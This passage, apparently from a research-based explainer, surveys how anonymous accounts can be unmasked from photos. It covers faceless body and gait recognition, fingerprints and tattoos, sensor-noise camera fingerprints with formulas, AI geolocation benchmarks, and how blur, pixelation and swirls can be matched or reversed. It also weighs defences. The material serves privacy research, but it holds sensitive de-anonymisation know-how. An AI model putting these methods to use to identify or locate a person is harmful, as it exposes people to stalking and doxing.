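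Suppose the keyboard forum from the earlier example holds a meet-up, and one member posts a group photo with everyone's username in the caption. The person behind the complaining account still hasn't posted their face, but it now appears in a photo captioned with their forum username. A searcher would have to work out which face belongs to which username, and then find another photo of that face with a real name attached.

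Photos uploaded by other people can also reveal the name. Acquisti and colleagues identified one participant through a picture uploaded by a friend. This single case shows that such identification is possible, but not how common it is.

Commercial search engines have made such pictures much easier to find. According to Michigan Public, PimEyes returns photos that many people did not know existed, including some in which they appear in the background of a restaurant or concert. InsideHook's *You Can Now Search Faces on the Internet With Disturbing Accuracy* describes a test in which a *New York Times* reporter searched for about a dozen colleagues. PimEyes found photos of all of them, including some they had never seen.

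Journalists probably appear online more often than most people, and a dozen is a small sample. The test also started with known faces and did not involve anonymous accounts. Face search engines already index many of other people's photos, but the evidence that those photos expose anonymous accounts comes only from individual cases.

### Recognising a person whose head is blacked out

Some accounts show their holder from behind, cropped at the neck or with a black box over the head. *Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) measured how identifiable people remain in such pictures. It used photos from Flickr albums, which show people at weddings, at conferences and on holiday, in varied poses and sometimes with their backs to the camera.

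The system starts with a box around a head, which may be covered, and uses the box's position to mark out the body and the wider scene. Seventeen neural networks process these regions, and each produces 4,096 numbers. Together, these nearly 70,000 numbers may reflect hair, build, a jacket or the room.

Next, the researchers give the system about ten tagged photos of each person, and it learns to score how well a new picture matches that person. They also retrain the networks on photos with covered heads, so that the networks learn to rely on whatever remains visible instead of treating the black box as an unusual face.

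Another network takes two pictures from the same album and estimates the probability that they show the same person. This helps when one picture shows a woman's face and another shows only her back and the same green coat. If the system recognises her in the first picture, it can also identify her in the second.

The last step chooses identities for all the untagged pictures together. Write Xᵢ for what picture i shows and Yᵢ for the identity the system gives it. The system looks for the identities that maximise

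(1/|V|) Σᵢ φ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) + (α/|E|) Σᵢⱼ 1[Yᵢ = Yⱼ] ψ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

The first sum is higher when the identities fit each picture considered separately, as scored by φ. The second is higher when two pictures that the pair network, ψ, scores as similar are given the same identity. The term 1[Yᵢ = Yⱼ] equals 1 if the two identities agree and 0 otherwise. V is the set of pictures, E is the set of compared pairs, and α is the weight given to the pairs. The researchers set α to 100 and kept only pairs with a match probability of at least 0.5, because weaker pairs spread mistakes through the album.

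They tested the system under two conditions. In the first, the tagged and untagged photos could come from the same event, so a person usually wore the same clothes in both. In the second, the tagged and untagged photos were taken on different days. The table gives the percentage of people the system named correctly, and the last column shows the result of always guessing the person who appears most often.

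| Test | Heads visible | All heads blacked out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same event, validation data, each picture alone | 91.5 | 80.9 | 1.04 |
| Same event, test data, with album step | 86.4 | 71.3 | 0.78 |
| Different days, validation data, each picture alone | 47.4 | 14.7 | 4.65 |
| Different days, test data, with album step | 51.1 | 23.9 | 1.97 |

Within one event, a black box over the head gives little protection, because clothes and surroundings identify most people. It protects much more across different days. Accuracy was 14.7 percent on the validation set, only about three times as good as guessing. On the test set it was 23.9 percent, about twelve times as good as guessing but still wrong about three times out of four.

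Covering a person's head in only some pictures works much less well. When the researchers blacked out a head in one picture and left the same person's head visible in others, the system named the person correctly 35.0 percent of the time across different days in the test data, compared with 19.6 percent before the album step. One uncovered picture in an album can therefore remove some of the protection gained by covering the rest. Oh and colleagues conclude that making sure no tagged photo exists from an event protects a user better than blacking out their own head in every photo from it.

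The experiment was easier than naming an unknown account holder. Everyone in the untagged photos was also among the tagged people (a closed set), and the different-days test involved only 199 people. A searcher with no suspects would have to choose among millions. Someone who already has photos of twenty colleagues faces a task much closer to the experiment, and could also do some of the comparison by eye. However, the networks were of a type introduced in 2012, and newer ones would probably do better with the same pictures.

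### Changed clothes and walking style

Clothes explain much of the gap between matching people within one event and across different days, so later researchers have tried to make software ignore clothing. In *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*, Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise a person across cameras, penalising it for using features that revealed the person's outfit. In a standard test with three indoor cameras, it ranked the right person first every time when clothes stayed the same, and 55.2 percent of the time when they changed. The faces in this test were visible, if often blurry, so the result for bodies alone would probably be lower.

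A video also shows how someone walks. Gait recognition programs usually reduce each frame to a silhouette and learn how its outline changes over a few steps. *GaitSet*, a 2019 paper by Chao, He and colleagues, reported 95.0 percent accuracy for people walking normally in a laboratory, 87.2 percent when they carried a bag and 70.4 percent when they wore a coat.

Gait recognition was much less accurate outside the laboratory. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) filmed 4,000 people in a supermarket for *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and A Benchmark*. The GaitSet program ranked the right person first in 36.7 percent of searches, and the researchers' own method did so in 46.3 percent. Larger networks reached about 74 percent by 2023. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, has funded systems that combine face, body shape and gait to recognise people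 up to a kilometre away.

Gait recognition is of little use against an account that posts only still photos. A searcher who has a video of the account holder walking also needs similar videos of named people to compare it with, and no public search engine seems to offer a collection of these. For anonymous accounts, gait recognition remains a laboratory result, although a government could build such a collection from its own camera footage.

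### Hands, fingerprints, tattoos and ears

People who keep their faces offline often show their hands, as the holder of the invented account did with the coffee cup. The back of a hand has veins, knuckle creases, freckles and sometimes scars. *Hand-Based Person Identification using Global and Part-Aware Deep Feature Representation Learning* (Baisa et al., 2022) describes a method that ranked the right person first in more than 90 percent of searches on a collection covering 190 people. But those photos showed open hands against a plain white background, whereas a hand around a cup has bent knuckles and a mostly hidden palm. The collection was also tiny compared with a city's population.

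In Britain, forensic anatomists led by Sue Black have compared suspects' hands with those of offenders in child abuse images that showed no face. The police already had a suspect, so the experts could photograph the suspect's hands from the same angle. They were checking whether the hands belonged to one known person, with much better material than a stranger could find online.

Fingerprints need a sharper photo, but police have large databases of them. In a case that South Wales Police made public in 2018, a photo of tablets on someone's palm showed part of a finger. A search of the national database failed because the visible part was too small, but officers had a suspect from other evidence and could compare the print directly with the suspect's. In 2021 an English court jailed a drug dealer who had used a pseudonym on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police had broken into.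 He had shared a photo of a block of cheese in his hand, and Merseyside Police analysed the finger and palm prints visible in the photo.

The EncroChat case is a clear example of a pseudonymous account tied to a person through a picture without a face, but it is a single case, and the police also had the suspect's messages. In 2014 a hacker reconstructed a German minister's thumbprint from photos taken at public events, which showed that the camera need not be close. There seems to be no published estimate of how often ordinary posted photos contain a usable print. Private searchers lack a fingerprint database, so the risk comes mainly from the police and from people who can get a suspect's prints another way.

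A tattoo is easier for an amateur to use, because a distinctive one is recognisable at a glance. In 2015 NIST tested software on a small collection of tattoo photos from law enforcement. The best programs found another photo of the same tattoo, or matched part of a tattoo to the whole, more than 90 percent of the time. They did badly at matching sketches and at finding similar tattoos on different people. There is no comparable measurement for the open web. A common design can mislead a searcher, since two people may have the same anchor in the same place, but a portrait of someone's dog is close to unique.

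Ears often stay visible when hair is tied back or a phone covers the face in a mirror selfie. *Ear Recognition: More than a Survey* (Emeršič, Štruc and Peer, 2017) compared the established methods on pictures of 100 people collected from the web. The best method ranked the right person first about half the time, although the same methods did so more than 90 percent of the time on older laboratory photos. Courts have reason to be careful with ear evidence. In 1998 an English jury convicted a man of murder partly because experts matched his ear to a print on a window. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2002, and DNA later showed that the print was not his.

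### Three good links can make a weak chain

Few of these clues lead directly to a name. Suppose the hand around the coffee cup has a small tattoo on the wrist, and a stranger's album from the keyboard meet-up shows someone with the same tattoo, facing away from the camera. Another photo in the album shows a person in the same clothes whose face is visible. A face search on that photo returns a staff page with a name.

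Say the searcher is right about the tattoo with probability 0.9, about the clothes with probability 0.8, and about the face with probability 0.7. If the three are independent, the whole chain is right with probability

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

The name has about a 50% chance of being right, even though each step seemed more likely right than wrong. If each link had a 95% chance of being right, a chain of three would have about an 86% chance, and a chain of six about 74%.

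Errors in a real chain are often connected. A very blurry album, for instance, may mislead the searcher about both the tattoo and the clothes. If the searcher doesn't know how the errors are related, the probability that all three links are right can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. It is 0.7 if the first two links are right whenever the face match is right, and 0.4 if no two links ever fail together. Multiplying the three figures gives the exact probability, even without independence, if each later figure is the chance that its link is right given that the earlier links are right, but a searcher seldom has such figures.

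Fresh evidence can repair a weak chain. Suppose the account once mentioned a week in Lisbon, and the person on the staff page posted pictures from Lisbon in the same week. If the true holder would pass this check 90 percent of the time and a wrong candidate 10 percent of the time, the probability rises from 0.504 to

(0.504 × 0.9) / (0.504 × 0.9 + 0.496 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The improvement depends on how often a wrong colleague would pass the check. If half of the office had gone to Lisbon for a trade fair, that rate would be 50 percent, and the probability would rise only to about 0.65.

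## What can the rest of a picture give away?

Two of the three pictures on the invented account, the desk and the wet street, show no part of its holder. The desk can still link the account to another that shows the same desk, and the street may show where the holder lives or works. Every photo also contains a faint noise pattern from the sensor of the phone that took it.

### Reused pictures and familiar rooms

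The easiest link to find is a picture that somebody posted on both accounts. Platforms resize and recompress uploads, so comparing the files byte by byte would miss the match. Software instead computes a short summary, called a perceptual hash, that changes little after resizing or recompression. One common method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. This gives 64 ones and zeros, and two copies of a picture usually differ in only a few of these digits. Cropping or mirroring the picture can change many more.

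Matching two different photos of the same room requires another method. The software looks for small distinctive details, such as the corner of a shelf or a scratch on the desk, and describes each in a way that changes little when the camera moves closer or tilts. It then checks whether the details found in both photos are arranged as they would be if the same room were seen from two positions. Newer programs compute an embedding of the whole picture, much as face recognition does for a face.

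A match proves less when many other people's photos would also match. Suppose the keyboard forum has 10,000 members, one of them is the account holder, and one member in 100 owns the same desk. A member with that desk has only about a 1 percent chance of being the holder. If the desk on the account also has a burn mark that only one such desk in 1,000 would have, and the searcher picks a member at random and finds both the desk and the mark in that member's photos, the probability rises to about 91 percent. Similarly, a reused meme is weak evidence because thousands of strangers may have posted it, whereas a holiday snapshot that appears on only two accounts is strong evidence.

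A program can also compare accounts' whole picture collections, for example by averaging the embeddings of each account's pictures and looking for similar averages. This could pick up a favourite filter or a habit of photographing keyboards from above. Many people share such habits, so the comparison is more useful for ranking candidates than for choosing one.

Researchers have built programs that use pictures to link profiles across networks, but these usually also use names, text or contacts, so some of their accuracy may come from reused usernames. Researchers need to know the right answers, so they often test the programs on people who openly list both accounts. Someone who picked a new pseudonym and kept their contacts separate has removed the easiest clues, and there seems to be no good estimate of how often pictures alone would identify them.

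### The pattern a sensor leaves

The pixels of a camera sensor do not all respond equally to the same light, because of tiny differences in manufacture. The resulting pattern is the camera fingerprint. A simple model of a photo is

I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ,

where I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is how far each pixel over- or under-responds, and Θ is all other noise. The scene and the other noise change from one photo to the next, while K stays the same.

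To estimate K, an analyst runs each photo through a filter that removes noise, then subtracts the cleaned photo from the original. The residue, W, contains part of the fingerprint along with random noise and traces of the scene. Averaging the residues of many photos cancels much of the rest and leaves the fingerprint. The usual estimate gives more weight to bright pixels, where the pattern is stronger:

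F = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ².

The calculation is done separately for each pixel. Photos of a plain bright sky work best, but a few dozen ordinary ones are usually enough.

The analyst then tests a new photo by computing its residue and correlating it with the pattern the suspected camera should have left:

ρ = corr(W, I·F).

If the photo came from another sensor, the correlation ρ should be close to zero. With n independent pixels, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.0003 for a photo of 12 million pixels and 0.001 for a copy reduced to 1 million. A correlation of 0.003 is about ten standard deviations above zero in the full photo, but only three in the copy. Comparing the copy with 10,000 unrelated cameras would produce more than a dozen correlations that high by chance.

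In practice, the small copy is even harder to match. Resizing weakens the fingerprint by blending neighbouring pixels, and compression discards much of it along with other fine detail. If somebody has cropped the photo, the software must also try many alignments, and each adds another chance of a false match.

In *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (2009), Goljan, Fridrich and Filler tested the method on more than a million Flickr photos from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. It missed the right camera about 2.4 percent of the time and made about 24 false matches per million comparisons. Flickr let people share full-size files, so the conditions were good by social media standards.

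Phones have since made the method less reliable. They merge several exposures into one photo, correct lens distortion and smooth away noise. In *A Leak in PRNU Based Source Identification* (2021), Iuliani, Fontani and Piva compared more than 240,000 pairs of Flickr images from 54 recent smartphone models. They found that many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei phones left patterns that matched those of other phones of the same model. They could not trace the problem to a single cause. The low false match rate from 2009 may therefore not hold for current phones.

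A match between two accounts suggests that the same phone took both sets of pictures, but it does not identify the phone's owner. Police who have seized a suspect's phone can take as many reference photos with it as they need. A private searcher has only the photos the accounts have posted, usually at reduced size, and no public search engine seems to index photos by the individual camera that took them.

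### Where was the photo taken?

A photo file may include the coordinates where the photo was taken. Many platforms delete these on upload, but the buildings and plants in the picture remain. Working out a location from them used to take practice, but vision-language models, which are AI models that can reason about images as well as text, now do it on request.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Doxing via the Lens* using DoxBench, a set of 500 photos they took with iPhones in six areas of California. The photos show people in public places, homes from the outside, and people at their homes. The researchers staged more than 100 of the scenes. They gave each model a photo without its coordinates, asked "Where is it?" and requested an address. For comparison, they gave the same task to 268 paid crowd workers, who had little experience with it but could search the internet.

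The table shows results for the first guess. The last column counts guesses within 564 metres, the radius within which Californian privacy law treats a location as precise.

| Who guessed | Photos answered (%) | Median error (km) | Within 564 m, of all photos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 99.1 | 37.22 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 4.63 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 4.35 | 17.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.8 | 5.46 | 14.7 |
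| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 | 30.86 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 0.40 | 6.0 |

The median errors leave out unanswered photos and extreme misses, so a model that answers only when the photo is easy looks more accurate than it is. GPT-4o has the smallest error in the table but answered only about one photo in eight. The last column is a fairer comparison, and there the best models did about three times as well as the crowd workers. However, the workers may not have tried very hard, and an experienced human would do better.

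Photos of homes were harder to place than photos of people in public. The hardest were 46 photos in which the surroundings appeared mainly as a reflection, for example in the side of a car. On average, the models' first guess was within 564 metres for only 3.5 percent of these. The researchers included them because a stalker in Japan had found a singer's home from a reflection in her eyes. DoxBench has no photos from inside private homes, so its results apply to the invented account's wet street but not to its desk.

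The models relied on many small clues, such as building styles, plants, rubbish bins, the text on street signs and the format of number plates. Covering one clue sometimes made the location harder to identify. For example, o3 named a church in the Chinese city of Suzhou when a steel cross was visible in the photo, but only the city when the researchers covered the cross. In other photos, the remaining clues were enough for an accurate guess.

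Letting o3 zoom in and search the web improved its guesses. Luo and colleagues used these tools to retest about 30 photos on which o3 had failed. The average error fell from 169 to 43 kilometres, and the number of photos placed in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine. Some of that improvement could be luck, because photos selected for a bad result tend to get a better one on a second attempt. In a separate test on 50 Google Street View images from around the United States, which had not been selected in this way, tools cut o3's median error from 6.42 to 1.09 kilometres and raised the share located within 564 metres from 16 to 34 percent. Street View images are already online, though, so a web search may help more with them than with a private snapshot.

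All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) tested newer ones on 500 street photos taken from a car in 18 European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2 percent of them within 500 metres and Gemini 3 Flash 41.6 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 placed only 11.4 percent, so newer models are not always better at this. The photos come from a well-known public research collection, and some models may have been trained on them.

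### How many people live within 564 metres?

A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers about one square kilometre. In a city with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, a correct guess at that precision narrows the search to about 3,000 people. GPT-5's median error of 4.35 kilometres corresponds to a circle of about 59 square kilometres, which would hold nearly 180,000 residents at the same density. The account holder may not live there, since people also take photos at work and on holiday.

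A location can reveal far more when combined with other facts. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a picture shows into four levels by how directly it identifies someone. A recognisable face is on the first level. Location cues are on the third, with age, gender and occupation, which identify nobody alone but may do so together. The paper cites a finding that postal code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87 percent of people in the United States.

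The invented account complains about an employer. If a searcher already knows the company and guesses that the wet street in the picture runs past a branch with 40 staff, the number of candidates falls from 3,000 to 40. The searcher can then identify the holder much more easily through a face search or a matching desk, unless the location is wrong and the holder is not among the 40.

### Putting several pictures together

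An account that has been active for years may reveal a workplace in one picture and a medical appointment in another. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can connect such details. They invented 40 people and gave each a written description and ten images, which included faces, documents and traces of travel.

In some tasks, a model had to decide whether two images belonged to the same person. In others, it had to match a known detail to the right person or follow a chain, such as from a face to a place and then to an identity. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a model anyone can download, scored an average of 0.874 out of 1 across English and Chinese. A much smaller version with 4 billion parameters scored 0.871. A model of that size can run on a good home computer, where no company could block such requests.

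GPT-5 scored only 0.46, mainly because it refused 45 percent of the questions. It was right on 91 percent of those it answered. With reasoning effort set to high, it refused about 68 percent. Refusals gave real protection in this test, but the model still had the ability to answer, and a searcher can switch to a model that refuses almost nothing.

These scores do not measure how often a model could name the holder of a real account. The test included only 40 people, and the researchers had built the connections into the material. Real accounts contain irrelevant pictures and misleading details, and often lack the detail that matters. The models also did not have to search the web for candidates.

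An AI agent can read a shop sign in one picture, look up the shop, compare the area with something the account once wrote, and use what it finds to continue the search. Pictures give such an agent more to check than text alone. Lermen and colleagues' agents have already linked accounts using only text, where older methods found almost none of the matches.

The main change is that each attempt takes less effort. A human investigator who needs an evening for each account has to choose targets carefully. Someone with an AI agent can run it on a thousand accounts and keep only the identifications where the evidence seems consistent. The search would be worthwhile even if most attempts failed, although some of the identifications kept would be wrong. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole process, from an anonymous account's pictures to a confirmed name, on people who were trying to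 stay hidden.

### Removing the clues before posting

Luo and colleagues tried several defences on DoxBench and found none satisfactory. A safety filter labelled the photos as harmless. Random noise helped only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture, and blurring the obvious clues left others in view.

Jin and colleagues' system, VeilLens, also looks for less obvious clues. A vision-language model first lists what in the photo could reveal the location, and how precisely. Other software finds each clue in the picture, and the user chooses which ones to remove. An image generator then replaces these with something less distinctive, such as an ordinary arch instead of a recognisable medieval gate. Finally, the model checks the edited photo for anything it missed.

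The table shows how many of the 500 European street photos Gemini 3.1 Pro could still locate to within each distance. GeoShield is an earlier defence that makes small changes to pixels throughout the image. GPT-Image-2 is a general image editor that the researchers prompted to hide the location.

| Guess within | No protection (%) | Text blurred (%) | GeoShield (%) | GPT-Image-2 (%) | VeilLens (%) |
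|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 40.2 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| 1 km | 55.2 | 50.2 | 36.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 10 km | 74.4 | 70.0 | 49.8 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 100 km | 87.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 50.4 | 52.8 |

Blurring text made almost no difference. VeilLens did best at short distances, though at 500 metres it beat GPT-Image-2 by only 14 photos out of 500. VeilLens changed about 20 percent of the pixels on average, while GPT-Image-2 changed nearly all of them.

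The researchers set VeilLens to hide the city and counted any guess within 10 kilometres as a failure, which happened with more than a third of the photos. In a run with 100 photos, each extra round of editing reduced the share that the attacking model placed within 10 kilometres, from 52 percent to 29 after one round, 19 after two and 15 after three. The later rounds sometimes had to repaint whole facades and road layouts, so the edited photo may no longer show the place the user wanted to share. Even so, 25 volunteers chose the edited version over the original in 106 of 150 comparisons.

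VeilLens also treats each photo separately. If the account posted the same street unedited two years ago, the new edit protects very little. Jin and colleagues do not claim to stop a patient expert or someone with private knowledge of the target, such as a former partner who may recognise the neighbourhood from whatever the software left in. By default, VeilLens sends the original photo to a commercial AI model for analysis, so the user has to trust the company that runs it, but the user can run a model on their own machine instead.

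*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for anonymising street images, such as those that mapping companies publish. It runs entirely on the operator's own computers. The system replaces every person it detects with a generated figure in randomly coloured clothes, and blurs number plates. Several AI agents then look for details that identify someone only in context, such as vehicle markings, and check one another's work for up to three rounds.

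To test the replaced figures, the researchers trained a program to recognise people by their whole appearance and gave it original photos to match against the edited ones. It ranked the right person first in 16.9 percent of searches, down from 62.4 percent without editing. Simple blurring hid people better, at 9.4 percent, but badly damaged the pictures. The program had learned only from unedited photos. An attacker might identify more people by retraining it on pictures with generated figures, as Oh and colleagues retrained their networks on pictures with covered heads.

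The search for other clues was less thorough. On 2,989 test photos with private details marked by hand, the system found about 26 percent of the marked area, compared with 78 percent for a detector trained on such photos. But in 1,525 street scenes, it found 1,107 items that its first stage had missed, mostly vehicle markings and signs with text. Each photo took more than two minutes on two professional graphics processors, which is too slow for a phone but acceptable for a company preparing a collection of photos.

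A model could probably still tell where the photos were taken, though Aufschläger and colleagues did not test this. Their system keeps most buildings and street layouts as they are. It also deliberately leaves traffic signs unchanged because they contain public information, but the text on signs was among the clues that the models used most on DoxBench.

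## How well do blurring, blocking and replacing a face protect?

Someone who wants to post a group photo can blur the faces, cover them with solid blocks or replace them with computer-generated ones. A solid block over the whole face removes everything recognition software could use in that area, and a good replacement protects almost as well. Blurring and pixelation protect less than most people would expect, because software can match faces that people can no longer make out.

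### What happens to the pixels

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbors. The averages overlap, so together they can still contain enough information to recover the original values. For example, a picture might have two pixels, with brightness 100 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A light blur that mixes three quarters of each pixel with one quarter of the other gives 125 and 175. Anyone who knows the weights can solve two equations with two unknowns and get 100 and 200 back. A heavy blur that mixes 51 percent with 49 percent gives 149 and 151. These equations also have an exact solution, but the difference between the pixels has shrunk from 100 to 2, so a small rounding error can ruin the result.

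Pixelation divides the face into squares and fills each square with its average colour. Here is a tiny grey picture of four by four pixels:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200 | 180 | 90 | 110 |
| Row 2 | 190 | 190 | 100 | 100 |
| Row 3 | 120 | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| Row 4 | 130 | 130 | 70 | 70 |

Pixelating the picture into four squares leaves the averages 190, 100, 130 and 70. A huge number of other pictures have the same four averages, so arithmetic alone cannot recover the original. But a searcher can still use the averages to identify the person in the picture. Suppose the photo is of a woman, and the searcher pixelates another photo of her and a photo of a stranger in the same way. The last column gives the distance from the first photo, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the averages.

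| Pixelated photo | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 190 | 100 | 130 | 70 | 0 |
| The woman on another day | 195 | 108 | 133 | 74 | 10.7 |
| A stranger | 150 | 140 | 110 | 90 | 63.2 |

The searcher never sees the woman's face, but her second photo is a much closer match than the stranger's. A pixelated face in a real photo often has a hundred or more squares, which gives the searcher far more to compare.

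A swirl rearranges pixels without averaging them over large areas. A solid block overwrites all the pixels it covers with the same colour, and a generated replacement overwrites them with somebody else's features.

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, express these differences mathematically. Let P stand for all possible photos of one person, Q for all possible photos of another, and M for the edit. The Rényi divergence D measures how easily the two sets can be told apart, and is 0 when they are indistinguishable. The researchers, who work at Meta, prove that

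- D(M(P), M(Q)) = D(P, Q) for an exact blur,
- D(M(P), M(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q) for pixelation,
- D(M(P), M(Q)) = 0 for a solid block.

An exact blur therefore leaves two people as distinguishable as before, at least to a program that can use all the information. Real software rounds its results, so a real blur loses some information. How much pixelation helps depends on the size of the squares and on how different the two people look.

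### Comparing blurred faces with blurred faces

Suppose the organiser of the keyboard meet-up blurs every face in the group photo. A searcher who suspects that one of the people works at a branch with 40 staff can copy the 40 portraits from the company's website, blur them by the same amount and look for the closest match, without restoring the face in the photo.

Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, called this approach parrot recognition because the attacker repeats the edit. They tested Eigenfaces, a simple recognition program from 1991, on portraits of 200 people from a US Army collection. In one test, the program compared the edited portraits with ordinary ones. In the other, the researchers edited both sets of portraits in the same way and retrained the program on edited faces.

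| Edit | Matched against ordinary portraits (%) | Matched against equally edited portraits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Bar over the eyes | 2 | 100 |
| Mask over eyes and nose | 1 | 100 |
| Pixelation | 99 | 100 |
| Whole face blacked out | 0 | 0 |

The eye bar seemed to work until the attacker added the same bar to the gallery photos. It then gave no protection, because the bar no longer set the masked photo apart from the gallery and the rest of the face was enough for a match. These figures exaggerate the danger, though, because each comparison used the same photo on both sides. A searcher normally has a different photo of the person, with different lighting and another expression.

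Newton and colleagues also proposed k-Same, an edit that guarantees a limit on recognition. The program picks a face from a collection, finds the k − 1 most similar faces, and averages all k pixel by pixel. It replaces each of the k faces with that average, then repeats the process with the remaining faces. Because the k edited pictures are identical, a recognition program must give the same answer for all of them, and that answer can be right for only one. No program can therefore match the pictures to the right people more than 1/k of the time, or 10 percent when k is 10. Newton and colleagues published a journal version in 2005.

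The guarantee that face averaging offers requires each person to appear in the collection only once. If the program averages a woman's face with different strangers' faces in two collections, an attacker who works out who is in both groups may find that she is the only person they share. An account holder with a single photo also needs other people's faces to average with their own. The averaged face can look blurry or ghostly.

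Neural networks later made parrot recognition work on photos the program had not seen. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained networks on edited pictures and tested them on other edited pictures of the same people. They used two collections, a small one with ten photos each of 40 people and a larger one with about 66,000 press photos of 530 celebrities. Pixelating with squares of 16 by 16 pixels reduced the faces in the small collection to 6 by 7 squares and the celebrities' faces to 14 by 14. The researchers also blurred the small collection with YouTube's face-blurring tool.

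| Test | Right on first guess (%) | Right person in top five (%) | Guessing once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, unedited | 95.0 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 40 people, pixelated | 96.3 | 98.8 | 2.5 |
| 40 people, YouTube blur | 57.8 | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| 530 celebrities, unedited | 75.5 | 86.1 | 0.19 |
| 530 celebrities, pixelated | 57.6 | 72.2 | 0.19 |

Pixelation made no real difference in the small collection, where the slightly higher score amounts to one photo out of 80. Among the celebrities, it reduced the network's accuracy by only about a quarter. The researchers themselves could not identify any of the faces that YouTube had blurred.

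Both studies are old, and current networks would probably do better on the same pictures. But both gave the attacker a lot of help. Everyone in the test photos was also in the training photos, which included more than 100 pictures of each celebrity on average. A searcher with one staff portrait per colleague has much less material.

### What newer tests find

*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the opposite result for pixelation. The study used two photo collections, with 600 and 800 people. The attacker edited known photos of everyone, computed embeddings with ArcFace, a standard recognition model, and trained a classifier to sort the embeddings by person. The classifier named the right person in 83 percent of unedited photos but only 1 percent of pixelated ones. Knowing the person's sex and ethnic group in advance raised the figure for pixelated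 photos to 4 percent.

Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues may have pixelated faces no more coarsely than in 2016, since they used a level of one sixteenth on faces of the same size. But their attack was weaker. They used ArcFace, which had learned from ordinary faces, and retrained only the last step, while McPherson and colleagues trained the whole network on pixelated pictures. They also had at most 20 training photos per person. The 1 percent figure is probably realistic for an attacker who runs standard software with modest effort, but relying on it against one who trains a network for the purpose would be risky.

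Mahloujifar and colleagues tested whether an attacker can undo the edit as well as match the picture despite it. Their program starts with random noise, blurs it, compares the result with the blurred picture, and adjusts the noise until the two match. To avoid identifying real people, they tested it on licence plates and on digits from photographed house numbers. The table shows how often software read the house-number digits correctly. It read 94.5 percent of unedited digits correctly, while always guessing the most common digit would score about 20 percent.

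| Edit | Read as it is (%) | Read after attempted reversal (%) | Read by a program trained on equally edited digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 56.8 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Heavier blur | 29.6 | 55.4 | 72.0 |
| Pixelated to 4 by 4 squares | 25.9 | 25.9 | 55.1 |
| Pixelated to 2 by 2 squares | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| One average colour | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

Reversal worked well on blur but did nothing for pixelation. The program searches for a picture that would match the edited one if edited the same way, and the pixelated picture already does, because pixelating it again changes nothing. Yet a program trained on digits pixelated to 4 by 4 squares still read more than half of them, so an edit that nobody can reverse may still fail to hide what was there.

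The attacker in the reversal test knew the exact blurring software and its settings, which a stranger would have to guess. The same pixelation should also hide a face better than a digit, because there are only ten digits and they look quite different from one another, while millions of faces differ much less. On licence plates, which people often blur lightly, reversal raised the share of characters that software could read from 35 to 88 percent.

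### Edits that can be undone

A swirl is the clearest case of a reversible edit. The software turns each pixel around the centre of the face, by a large angle near the middle and a small one near the edge. If a pixel lies at distance r from the centre, its angle changes from θ to

θ′ = θ + a(1 − r/R),

where R is the radius of the swirl and a is its strength. Turning every pixel back by the same amount restores the face, apart from some slight softening. Someone who doesn't know a can try different values until the features line up.

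In 2007 Interpol asked the public to help identify a man who appeared in about 200 photos of child sexual abuse. A swirl effect had hidden his face, but specialists at Germany's federal police reversed it and obtained a clear portrait. Interpol published the portrait, several people recognised him, and Thai police arrested him less than two weeks later.

In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) tested 15 ways of anonymizing faces and found 11 of them at least partly reversible. They assumed an attacker who doesn't know how the edit works but can apply it to other people's photos, as anyone could with a website that blurs faces automatically. They edited photos of 4,500 celebrities and trained a neural network to turn each edited photo back into the original. They then ran the network on edited photos of 300 other people and used ordinary face recognition on the results.

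Edits that only shuffled blocks or pixels gave almost no protection, since the network learned the rearrangement and recognized faces nearly as accurately as in untouched photos. Blur, pixelation, random noise and a bar over the eyes were partly reversible. Two versions of k-Same and two programs that generate a new face protected best. Recognition stayed below 15 percent for each of these four methods, compared with 0.3 percent for random guessing among 300 people.

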